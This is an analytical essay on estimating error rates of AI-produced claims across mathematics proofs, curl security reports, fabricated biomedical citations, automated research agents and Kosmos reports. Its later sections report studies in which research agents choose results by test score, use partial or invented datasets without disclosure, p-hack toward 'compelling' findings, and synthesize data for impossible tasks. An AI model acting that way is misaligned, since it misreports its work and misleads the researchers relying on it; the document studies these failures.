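The error rate is easier to calculate per manuscript than per family, because nobody has reported which families the three withdrawn papers belong to. Those papers may have contained principal results or only consequences. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) still counts 372 families after the withdrawals, so they don't seem to have eliminated any family.

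If each of the 372 families has one main result, the 42% with a formal proof come to about 156 results. Each appears in at least one manuscript, so if no two share a manuscript, at least 156 of the 722 manuscripts have a formally proved main result and at most 566 do not.

| Manuscripts counted as wrong | Number | Share of 722 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those withdrawn on the first day | 3 | 0.4% |
| Those withdrawn or revised on the first day | 17 | 2.4% |
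| All those that may lack a formally proved main result | 566 | 78% |

The second row is too strict for most purposes, because an outdated citation does not make a theorem false. First Proof's referees would have passed a paper that needed only minor repairs. The third row's figure depends on the formal statements matching the manuscripts' claims, and it rises to 82% if only 127 main results have formal proofs, as Hindustan Times reported in October. The difference between 127 and 156 may come from formalizations OpenAI added later or from a different way of counting.

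A range from 0.4% to 78% is nearly useless to a mathematician deciding whether to build on one of these papers. New formal proofs can lower the upper bound and newly discovered errors can raise the lower bound, but neither process gives a fair estimate of the error rate in the meantime. A wrong proof can't be formalized as it stands, so the papers still waiting for a formal proof probably contain a growing share of the mistakes. According to thezvi, all three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean proofs.

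Expert opinion suggests the true error rate is well below the ceiling. Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that had not been formalized. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he also suspected more errors would turn up.

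thezvi is more optimistic, arguing that the model's own checking must be good because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found far more by now. This depends on how many manuscripts they have checked. If 10% of the manuscripts were wrong, or about 72, readers who had carefully checked one in 20 would have found three or four bad ones, which is about the number withdrawn. If readers had checked half, the same three errors would suggest an error rate below 1%. The three withdrawals also stem from a single mistake, which makes them even weaker evidence about the rate.

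Careful readers may have covered only a small part of the collection. Many papers are over 100 pages long. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Whether that is one of the 30 or one of the seven, the share is much smaller than in the release as a whole, so the formal proofs may be concentrated in other fields.

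Poor writing slows readers down further. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the papers he looked at, which he thought cited other people's work better. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the solution to one of his favourite problems. The same writer asked ChatGPT about the release, and the reply called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination", but someone would have to check that claim too.

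### What a random audit would add

Reading all 722 manuscripts could take years, but a random sample would quickly narrow the range of possible error rates. Suppose auditors picked 100 of the 719 remaining manuscripts at random and specialists read each one closely. If a share *p* of the manuscripts were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be about (1 − *p*)^100. This chance is 4.8% when *p* is 3%, and smaller for any higher rate. A sample without errors would therefore put the error rate below about 3% at 95% confidence.

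The exact limit would be slightly lower, at 19 wrong manuscripts among the 719, because the sample would cover a seventh of the collection. Adding the three withdrawn manuscripts gives at most 22 of the original 722, so a hundred careful readings could lower the limit on the error rate from 78% to 3.0%.

Under the statistical rule of three, finding no errors in a sample of *n* items puts the error rate below about 3/*n*. Putting the rate below 1% would take an error-free sample of about 300 manuscripts. Finding five wrong manuscripts in a sample of 100 would put the rate between roughly 2% and 11%, and finding 20 would put it between roughly 13% and 29%.

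The sample has to be random to avoid verification bias. Random selection also deals with errors that spread from one paper to another, as the sign error did, because every manuscript has the same chance of being chosen whether or not its errors came from another manuscript.

The calculation assumes that the auditors find every error. If they noticed only 80% of the faulty manuscripts, a clean sample would put the rate below 3.7% instead. They would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as an error, and finding rediscoveries would require a separate literature search.

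Finding referees would be the hardest part of an audit. First Proof needed 30 mathematicians for 39 submissions, on problems with human proofs of eight pages or less. At that ratio, an audit of 100 manuscripts would need 77 mathematicians, and many of the manuscripts are far longer. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results, and the advisory group wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide how such money is spent. Some of it could reasonably fund an audit.

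### The case for publishing the failures

Sutherland argues that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. He considers this a normal part of open science. Hindustan Times similarly argues that knowing which problems the model could not solve would help people judge its abilities and limits.

If OpenAI published a list of failed problems, others could calculate success rates by field and difficulty and try the same problems with other models. To calculate the error rate among the model's claims, they would also need OpenAI to publish what the model wrote about each problem it failed to solve.

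An audit of those outputs could find a very different error rate from an audit of the manuscripts. If each family answers one problem, about 3,600 problems have no published result. Suppose a random sample of 100 of these showed that the model had confidently presented false solutions to 60 and admitted failure on the other 40. That would imply about 2,160 false claims in total. Even if all 372 published families were correct, 85% of the model's claims would be false. A mathematician could then trust almost everything in OpenAI's repository and still have good reason to expect a false proof when giving the same model a new open problem.

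OpenAI says it released the results to "push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics". The advisory group had asked it to stop testing unreleased models on open problems, but OpenAI defends the practice as a way to develop better tools for scientists. According to Free Press Journal, the company expanded these evaluations because its existing mathematics benchmarks had become too easy. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers, warns that some of the unformalized results may have problems, and says it will withdraw any it can't repair. It has promised better citations and explanations in future releases.

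Townsend thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first, because mathematicians are sceptical of AI. That would have spared readers the withdrawn papers, and the first batch would have had an error rate close to zero. But it would have delayed the other results, which the advisory group wanted released as soon as possible. It would also have made the model look more reliable than it is, unless OpenAI had said how many unverified proofs it was holding back.

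OpenAI could have listed the problems its AI failed to solve without making the same compromise, because such a list needs no proofs, referees or formalization. It gave no reason in its announcement for leaving the list out.

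## AI-written vulnerability reports at the curl project

AI companies hold most of the counts needed to calculate an error rate in mathematics, but in software security the people who receive the claims often hold them. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. In 2025 its maintainers complained so much about worthless AI-written security reports that the technology press covered it. For years they had also counted how many reports they received and how many they confirmed, so the bad reports can be compared with a total.

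Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish programmer, founded curl in the 1990s and still leads the project. The program has about 176,000 lines of code and, by the project's estimate, thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles.

### What a report claims and how the maintainers check it

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to harm a program's users. Someone who reports one to curl claims that the flaw exists, that it is dangerous and that the project doesn't know about it yet. Any of these claims can be false. If the flaw is real but harmless, the maintainers call it "just a bug" and usually fix it anyway.

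To check a report, the maintainers read the relevant code, compare its behaviour with the documentation and try to trigger the problem themselves. They often have to question the sender too. When they confirm a vulnerability, they grade its severity as low, medium, high or critical and give it a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that three or four members of the security team each spend between 30 minutes and three hours on a report. Checking a report that a chatbot user can produce in minutes therefore takes between 1.5 and 12 hours of work in total.

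A well-written false report takes longer to reject than a clumsy one. In December 2023, a stranger reported a supposed memory error in neat English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding any such error. He then questioned the sender, whose answers looked machine-written, and closed the report that afternoon.

Some reports are hard to judge. Stenberg's weekly email of 18 April 2026 describes how he confirmed a vulnerability on a Friday afternoon, then changed his mind and decided it was just a bug. Another sender appealed to MITRE, which settles disputes over CVE numbers, because curl had refused to give his bug one. MITRE took more than four months to agree with curl.

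### From 15% to 5% and back

In April 2019, curl began paying for confirmed vulnerabilities through a bug bounty on HackerOne, a website that handles security reports for many projects. Most reports were wrong even before ChatGPT existed. Over two years up to spring 2022, curl received 129 reports and confirmed 17, so 87% failed.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Judged AI-made |
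| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two years to spring 2022 | 129 | 17 (13%) | No figure |
| Bounty up to January 2024 | 415 | 64 (15%) | No figure, but two examples described |
| January to early July 2025 | About two a week | About 5% | About 20%, all of them bad |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | Almost all |

The first two rows overlap because the bounty was already running in 2022. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the confirmed share for all of 2025 below 5%. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying over $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities. The project briefly took reports on GitHub instead, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for reports.

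From that day, the reports were different. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that "slop", his word for careless AI output, was no longer a problem, and that the share of reports that were confirmed had returned to its 2024 level or slightly above. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

The error rate fell, but the maintainers had more reports to reject. If curl received 100 reports over some period in 2025 and confirmed five, at the rates of spring 2026 it would have received 200 in the same amount of time and confirmed 31. Unconfirmed reports would have risen from 95 to 169.

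Correct reports also take work, because each one needs a fix and a public notice. By 17 November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described spending almost all his days on security reports and wrote that his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time. The project accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that the maintainers could rest.

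### Good AI reports are harder to recognize

The 2025 figures can't give an error rate for AI-written reports. About 20% of submissions were AI slop, but only bad reports counted as slop, so that group's error rate is 100% by definition. The same is true of the list of 21 slop reports that Stenberg published that July. To calculate a rate, he would also have needed to know how many good reports came from people who had used AI.

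In May 2025, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that everyone who submitted a report would have to declare whether they had used AI, and that the project would ban anyone who sent slop (reproduced in Willison, 2025). According to LWN, the disclosure requirement worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI.

The maintainers therefore had to infer AI use from the writing. Stenberg's slides for a February 2026 talk list signs such as excessive politeness, perfect English and unnecessary capital letters. A sender who understood a correct AI finding and described it in their own words would show none of these signs, while one who pasted in a false finding would probably show several and might reveal more when questioned.

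In the May 2025 announcement, Stenberg also wrote that curl had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help". That may have been true, or the project may have received valid AI-assisted reports without recognizing them. The first correct report that Stenberg attributed to AI arrived that August from Big Sleep, a Google team that openly uses an AI agent to look for vulnerabilities. He wrote that the reporting process "felt very human". If an anonymous researcher had sent the same report, he might have credited it to a human.

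Some bad AI reports also went unrecognized. In July 2025, Stenberg described "human slop", reports that were just as bad but showed no clear sign of AI, although he often suspected it. The true share of bad AI reports is therefore probably higher than 20%. The error rate is distorted by the difference between how often the maintainers recognized bad AI reports and how often they recognized good ones.

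Suppose people used AI for 100 reports, of which 80 were wrong, and the maintainers recognized AI in 60% of the wrong reports but only 10% of the correct ones. They would attribute 48 wrong reports and two correct ones to AI, so the apparent error rate would be 96% instead of 80%. The selection formula gives the same result with a ratio of six. The other 18 correct reports would improve the apparent record of human researchers.

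This problem has nearly disappeared because almost everyone now uses AI. In October 2026, Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months and that every one had involved AI to some extent. The confirmed share of all reports is therefore now approximately the confirmed share of AI-assisted ones. It is 15–16%, close to what people achieved without AI, although the mix of claims changes over time and the remaining vulnerabilities may be harder to find. But "to some extent" would also include a report from someone who found a flaw unaided and used a chatbot only to polish the English.

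### Payment, better tools and the sender's filter

In its notice about the end of the bounty, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the curl project blamed payment for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The average reward was about $1,150 for each confirmed vulnerability. Even a sender with a 1% chance of being right could expect about $11.50 per report, a decent return for a few minutes' work with a chatbot.

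HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programmes that offered bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. Over four quarters, curl's reports increased sharply while theirs stayed flat or declined slightly, so payment alone can't explain the increase. Stenberg could not say why curl was affected more. He also thought many of the senders believed they were helping.

The change in reports after the bounty ended is hard to interpret for a different reason. Reports fell substantially in February, but curl had also moved to GitHub at the same time, so some senders may not have known where to submit them. Reports then rose to record levels on HackerOne, even though curl no longer paid for them. Ending the payments may have driven away careless senders, but it can't explain why so many careful ones arrived.

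In *New problem*, Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that the main reason for the shift was better tools. HackerOne had changed almost nothing, and many projects that don't use it had seen the same shift. When he asked on social media, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. He called this poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed no change had less reason to reply.

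Better AI tools can improve reports by producing fewer false claims or by making false claims easier for the sender to catch. Stenberg notes that AI tools now often write a small program that demonstrates the flaw, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a reporter's work. The sender can run this program before submitting the report.

The confirmed share therefore depends on both the model and the sender. Suppose a model produces 100 suspected vulnerabilities, of which five are real. A sender who forwards all of them has a confirmed share of 5%. Another sender tests them first, discards 70 of the 95 false ones and forwards the remaining 30, for a confirmed share of 17%. The difference between their shares is as large as the change at curl between 2025 and 2026, even though both senders use the same model.

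### AI findings that someone screened first

Researchers who used AI carefully were already finding real bugs in curl while the slop was at its worst. In September 2025, Joshua Rogers accurately reported one problem, then sent a list of more than 200 suspected issues found mostly with ZeroPath, an AI code analyzer. The maintainers made about 50 fixes based on it. Rogers then sent lists of 47 and 158 issues, and Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle reported about 20 more.

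The maintainers fixed about 25% of the issues on the first list, but the other 75% were not all errors. Stenberg wrote that they included some false positives but also many minor points that the maintainers didn't consider worth changing or didn't quite agree with. Rogers had also called the items suspected issues, which is a weaker claim than calling them vulnerabilities. By May 2026, AI analyzers had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of the findings were vulnerabilities with CVE numbers.

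Two later scans allow a more exact count because the tools labeled their findings as vulnerabilities and the maintainers judged every one. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release publicly, used it to scan curl's code. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, each of which the model had rechecked against the source code, but the curl team confirmed only one of them.

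The second scan came from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for examining open-source software. In November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reported the verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Set of reports | Number | Vulnerability | Just a bug | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bounty up to January 2024 | 415 | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Ordinary reports in 2026 | No total | About 15% | About 43% | About 42% |
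| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The second row combines a confirmed share from April with an average for bugs that Stenberg gave in November, so it is approximate.

The error rate of the OSS Scanner batch is 89% if a claim has to be a vulnerability to count as correct, and 9% if any real bug counts. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. They did worse than the human reports of the early 2020s by the stricter standard but far better by the looser one. Only one finding was completely backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

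The 11% also depends on how strict curl's maintainers are. Earlier that autumn, they had narrowed what counts as a low-severity vulnerability because AI tools kept finding problems that required absurd combinations of settings. Under the old standard, they would probably have confirmed more of the 45. The confirmed share could therefore fall because recipients have become stricter, even if the tools are as good as before.

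The batch also leaves out the scanner's most important find. Luna Tong of Anthropic discovered the flaw with it on 15 September, before curl joined the service. Stenberg called the flaw one of the worst in curl in a long time, and it was the project's first high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. Including it would barely change the percentages, because they count every flaw equally, whatever its severity.

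A review by Trail of Bits, a security company, had a lower confirmed share. One of its engineers spent a week reviewing curl in June 2026, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 June that the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. That is about 5%, the same share as for the slop-filled reports of 2025, but the engineer had not claimed that all 22 issues, which varied in severity, were vulnerabilities.

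### One biomedical paper in 277

Invented references are another AI failure that regularly makes the news. A chatbot cites a nonexistent study with a plausible title, often naming real researchers as its authors, and somebody publishes the citation. Individual cases can't show how common this is, but *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, 2026), a letter to The Lancet, searched for such references in 2,471,758 biomedical papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026.

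For each reference with an identification number in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, their program compared the cited title with the title listed under that number. When the titles differed, it filtered out formatting problems, partly with a language model, and searched four databases for the cited title. If the title appeared in none of them, it classified the reference as fabricated. It checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers.

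One in 2,828 papers from 2023 had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from early 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a 12-fold increase in two years. That appears to be the rise in fabricated references per 10,000 papers, because the share of papers affected rose about tenfold.

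Three reviewers checked 500 of the program's results and found that 91% of the references it called fabricated really were. Nobody measured how many fabricated references it missed. It also skipped the 23% of references without a PubMed number, which were mostly to websites, books and reports.

One in 277 is the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference. The audit checked an average of about 39 references per paper, so a paper could have 38 genuine references and still count as affected. Papers with longer reference lists also have more chances to contain a fake, which may be why review articles had the highest rate, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Over the whole period, one in 24,000 checked references was fabricated.

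Even that figure is not the error rate of AI-written references, because people wrote most of the 97.1 million without AI and nobody knows how many AI contributed. Topaz and colleagues say some of the fakes may instead come from deliberate misconduct or from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent papers. The audit also could not count the fakes that authors, reviewers and editors removed before publication.

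Topaz and colleagues cite earlier studies that estimated the error rate directly and found that language models fabricated 30–69% of the biomedical references they wrote. The audit is compatible with any rate in that range. In early 2026, it found about 57 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, among roughly 390,000 checked. If AI wrote all the fakes and nobody removed any, AI would have written only about 190 references per 10,000 papers at a fabrication rate of 30%, or 83 at 69%. If authors and editors had caught nine out of ten fakes, AI would have written about ten times as many references in the drafts, with the same 57 fakes left in the published papers.

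## Automated research systems that choose which result to report

Automated research systems run many experiments, pick one result and write a paper about it, so selection can change the error rate before any person has seen a claim. In reports to curl, by contrast, people do the filtering when careful senders test AI findings before submitting them.

### From an idea to a finished paper

An early example is The AI Scientist, which researchers at Sakana AI, Oxford and the University of British Columbia built for machine-learning research. It proposes ideas, writes code to test them, runs the experiments and describes the results in a paper with charts and a literature review. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it generated hundreds of papers in a week.

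*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes how two later systems choose among their experiments. Agent Laboratory scores each finished experiment from 0 to 1 and builds on the highest-scoring one. The AI Scientist v2 explores a branching tree of experiments, compares several candidates at once and picks the most promising one to develop further or report. The paper that either system then writes need not mention the other experiments.

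Machine-learning researchers normally split their data into three parts. They fit a method to the training data, compare versions of it on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to measure how well the final version works. If test scores also influence which version they report, the reported score is likely to be too high, because a version can be chosen for scoring well on the test data by chance.

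### Twenty runs of a method with no effect

Suppose a system tries a useless method in 20 independent runs, and each run has a 5% chance of showing a seemingly significant improvement. The chance that no run shows such an improvement is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance that at least one does is 64%. A paper that reports only one such run could describe it accurately and still mislead readers.

As with announced proofs, readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret the result. The usual measure of surprise is the p-value, the chance that a useless method would do at least this well in a single run. A useless method has a 1% chance of producing a p-value of 0.01 or lower in one run, an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent runs, and a 63% chance in 100. The last two figures are lower when runs share data, because those runs tend to succeed or fail together.

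Reporting only the best of many runs can greatly increase the error rate among claims. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 methods, 100 work, and a single run detects a working method 80% of the time. A system that runs each method once and reports the significant results makes 45 wrong claims and 80 correct ones, an error rate of 36%. If it runs each method 20 times and reports the best run, it makes about 577 wrong claims and 100 correct ones, an error rate of 85%.

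### Four tests of two systems

Luo and colleagues tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering measures of accuracy, and choosing results by their test scores. They invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the systems' training data. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol", determines whether the right answer is "accept" or "reject". The systems had to develop a program that learns the rule from examples.

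For the first test, the researchers offered 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, under random code names and in random order, and asked each system to choose four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 favoured easy datasets when the prompt included the best previous score on each. The easiest level made up 47% of its choices with those scores, compared with 18% without them.

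To test for leakage, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on the test answers. Neither system trained on them, but in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the dataset or made up its own. Four of these runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither of the resulting papers disclosed it. Some of The AI Scientist's papers didn't disclose it either.

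These counts come close to an error rate because they include every run. The shares are 25% and 10%, but with only 20 runs per system, the 95% intervals are 9% to 49% and 1% to 32%. The systems did report some poor results. Agent Laboratory reported a test accuracy below 54% in seven of its 20 runs, when guessing would give 50%.

The third test offered two equally reasonable measures of accuracy, one weighted towards items with many different shapes and the other towards items with many colours. The researchers corrupted the test labels so that one measure came out lower than the other. Both systems chose what to report arbitrarily, but their choices didn't systematically favour good results. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs in which the instructions listed it first, even when it was the lower one. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs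 and used measures of its own choice instead.

### Choosing by the test score

The fourth test found a clear bias in both systems. For each system, Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects and took five candidate experiments from each that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then made a second version of each set in which only the test scores were reversed, so that the best candidate had the worst test score and vice versa. Each system chose ten times per project from each version. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same candidates about equally often from both.

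| Rank by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8% | 20.5% | 8% | 1% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3% | 15% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 5 (worst) | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the lowest-ranked candidate from the original set, but chose that candidate about half the time once it had the best test score. Agent Laboratory was less sensitive to test scores and still chose the originally top-ranked candidate most often. Both systems had access to the test scores during selection, so developers could remove this particular bias by withholding them.

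The reversed scores are artificial. In real projects the three rankings often agree, in which case the test scores don't change the choice. The experiment therefore shows that test scores influence the choice, but it doesn't measure how many false claims result.

The inflation also depends on how noisy the test scores are. With 10,000 test items, as in this task, the score of a method that is right 80% of the time typically varies by 0.4 percentage points. Picking the best of five equally good candidates would inflate the score by about half a point if their errors were independent. With 100 test items, the inflation would be nearly five points.

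*AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on a newer research agent, cites earlier experiments on a set of machine-learning competitions. Choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The test scores also determined the medals, so the experiments can't show how much of that gain would remain on new data.

### What an auditor can detect from the paper

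Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could find these faults. They did not test human reviewers. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, and inserted it by hand where it was rare. The model was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the system's logs and code.

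For selection by test score, the auditor flagged 32% of the faulty projects and 25% of the sound ones when it had only the paper. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 67% and 27%. If a conference rejected every flagged paper, the paper-only audit would pass 68% of faulty papers and 75% of sound ones, a selection ratio of 0.91. The audit with logs and code would pass 33% and 73%, a ratio of 0.45. If half the submissions were faulty, 48% of the accepted papers would be faulty after the paper-only audit, and 31% after the audit with logs and code.

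A human expert might notice more than Gemini did, but neither could tell from reading a paper how many experiments were discarded if the paper leaves them out.

### Newer agents

The models behind these two systems are now old, but follow-up work from 2026, using different tests, found related behaviour in much stronger models. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated an employment programme with 2,000 participants and no effect on anything. They gave the data to AI coding agents and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. A single test chosen in advance would have given a false alarm 5% of the time.

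The data contained nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured at two dates. Eighteen independent tests would produce at least one significant result in 60% of datasets, and it would take about 76 tests to reach 98%. The agents could try many more analyses than these eighteen, because they could also restrict the sample or change the statistical model.

The prompt asked the agents for a compelling finding, which encouraged them to select among results, but it also encouraged them to discuss how exploratory the finding was. A report could therefore contain a false positive along with a fair warning that the finding was exploratory. Selective reporting also varies between models and tasks. On data from a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the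 same analysis regardless of the result.

AI systems also still make up datasets. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models 33 tasks that they could not complete honestly, and found integrity problems in 34% of the 231 runs. When data was missing, all seven models generated synthetic data instead of reporting that the task was impossible, though some disclosed it. Removing language from the prompt that pressured the models to finish cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but they still synthesized data as often as before. Because none of the tasks could be completed honestly, 34% is not a base rate for ordinary research.

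### What a complete log recovers

A log of every experiment gives the number of attempts, which the paper reporting the chosen result leaves out. *Auto-FL-Research* (2026) describes a system that records each candidate's score and running time and labels the candidate "keep", "discard" or "crash". A reader can use such a log to compare the reported result with the rest and check what information the system used to choose it.

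In one analysis, Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna for a compelling finding about immigration and support for welfare. It reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less likely to think the government should be responsible for the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.012. According to its log, the model had tried six welfare questions and picked this one because it had "the clearest negative estimate". It had described the extra analyses as a "breadth check".

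Treating the six as independent tests raises the p-value to 0.072, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. But this correction may be too severe, because answers to the six questions are probably related and the agent might have chosen this one anyway. The researchers therefore had the agent repeat the task on 1,000 random subsets of the countries. It was about 2.4 times as likely to choose the same analysis when the result looked at least as strong as the original. Correcting for this tendency gave a p-value of 0.030, so the finding remained significant.

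Repeating the agent's work in this way doesn't require a count of its attempts, but it takes hundreds of runs and makes real effects harder to detect. In simulations where the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 50% of the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance.

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated papers. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the records of a long run are complete enough to reconstruct it, but that finding out which approaches failed takes substantial review. Logs also cover only the runs that someone submits, so a person could run the system ten times and submit only the best paper and its log. First Proof's result of seven out of ten similarly omitted which system had solved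 each problem.

### Testing the winner on fresh data

A system can legitimately choose its best candidate if the final test uses data that played no part in the choice. A useless method that looks significant in its best run out of 20 still has only a 5% chance of passing a fresh test, so its overall chance of producing a claim falls from 64% to 3.2%. In the example with 1,000 methods, about 29 useless methods and 80 working ones would pass, and the error rate would fall from 85% to 27%. Readers would no longer need the number of discarded runs to interpret the final p-value, but they would need to know how often the system used the fresh data. If it kept testing new winners on the same data until one passed, the chance of a false claim would rise again.

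Gunsilius and colleagues reran their agents' programs on new simulated data that contained no effects. Programs that had almost always given significant results on the original data did so only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. The individual tests were therefore sound, and the high rate of false alarms came from how the agents had chosen them.

Some systems check the result they select. The system in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) picks the best of many configurations, then reruns it with new random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. This catches a lucky training run, but it can't show whether the configuration works on a different problem.

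Selection on validation data may also do less harm than the 20-run example suggests. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026), Claude agents improved models on eight machine-learning tasks by repeatedly checking the models' validation scores. A new agent given only the training data and a 32-token summary of the winning strategy could largely match the result, so the strategy can't have depended much on quirks of the validation data. But when agents had access to that data and were told to maximize the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-back data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

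Testing a program on separate data also doesn't establish that the idea behind it is good. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had AI agents write several programs for each idea and kept the one with the best score. In one of their two set-ups, the selected programs beat the baseline by an average of about 1.5 percentage points on the data used to choose them and 0.8 points on separate data. New programs written from the same ideas beat it by only 0.35 points. A few tasks account for most of the drop from 0.8 to 0.35, and on the median task the new programs scored only 0.02 points lower than the selected ones.

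## Kosmos and A-Lab: findings that need an experiment to check

A machine-learning agent can retest its own result by running more code. In biology or chemistry, new evidence often has to come from a laboratory, and the experiment may take months and still not settle the question. People who check AI findings in these fields therefore often use quicker methods, such as repeating the calculation, searching published papers for support or reanalysing the original measurements. These checks catch some errors, but a finding can pass all of them and still be false or already known.

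### How experts judged 102 Kosmos statements

Kosmos is an AI system from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and a research objective, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and forming hypotheses. On average, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers per run. At the end, it writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication.

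In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured how many of these statements were accurate. They took 102 statements from three reports that they call representative, though the main text doesn't explain how they chose them. They sorted the statements into results of data analysis, facts from the literature, and interpretations that combine the two. Expert scientists tried to confirm each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They marked a statement "supported" if they succeeded and "refuted" if they got a different result.

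The experts supported 79.4% of the statements. The paper gives only percentages for the three types, but just one set of whole numbers fits them.

| Type of statement | Number | Supported | Refuted | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 (85.5%) | 8 | 14.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 (82.1%) | 5 | 17.9% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 (57.9%) | 8 | 42.1% |
| All | 102 | 81 (79.4%) | 21 | 20.6% |

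With only 19 interpretations, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about a third to 80%. Even this range may be too narrow, because statements from the same report can share a mistake.

The abstract describes the judges as independent scientists. The paper also credits ten of its coauthors, one of them an Edison employee, with evaluating Kosmos's output, but doesn't specify whether any of them judged these 102 statements.

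Judges could at first answer "unsure". If they did so because a statement was badly worded or incomplete, the team clarified it or added information and asked for a definite verdict. This is a fair way to find out whether the underlying claim is right, but readers of a Kosmos report have to work with the original wording. It also removes "unsure" as a final verdict, even though in empirical science it is often the right one because nobody can tell yet.

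### Why interpretations did worst

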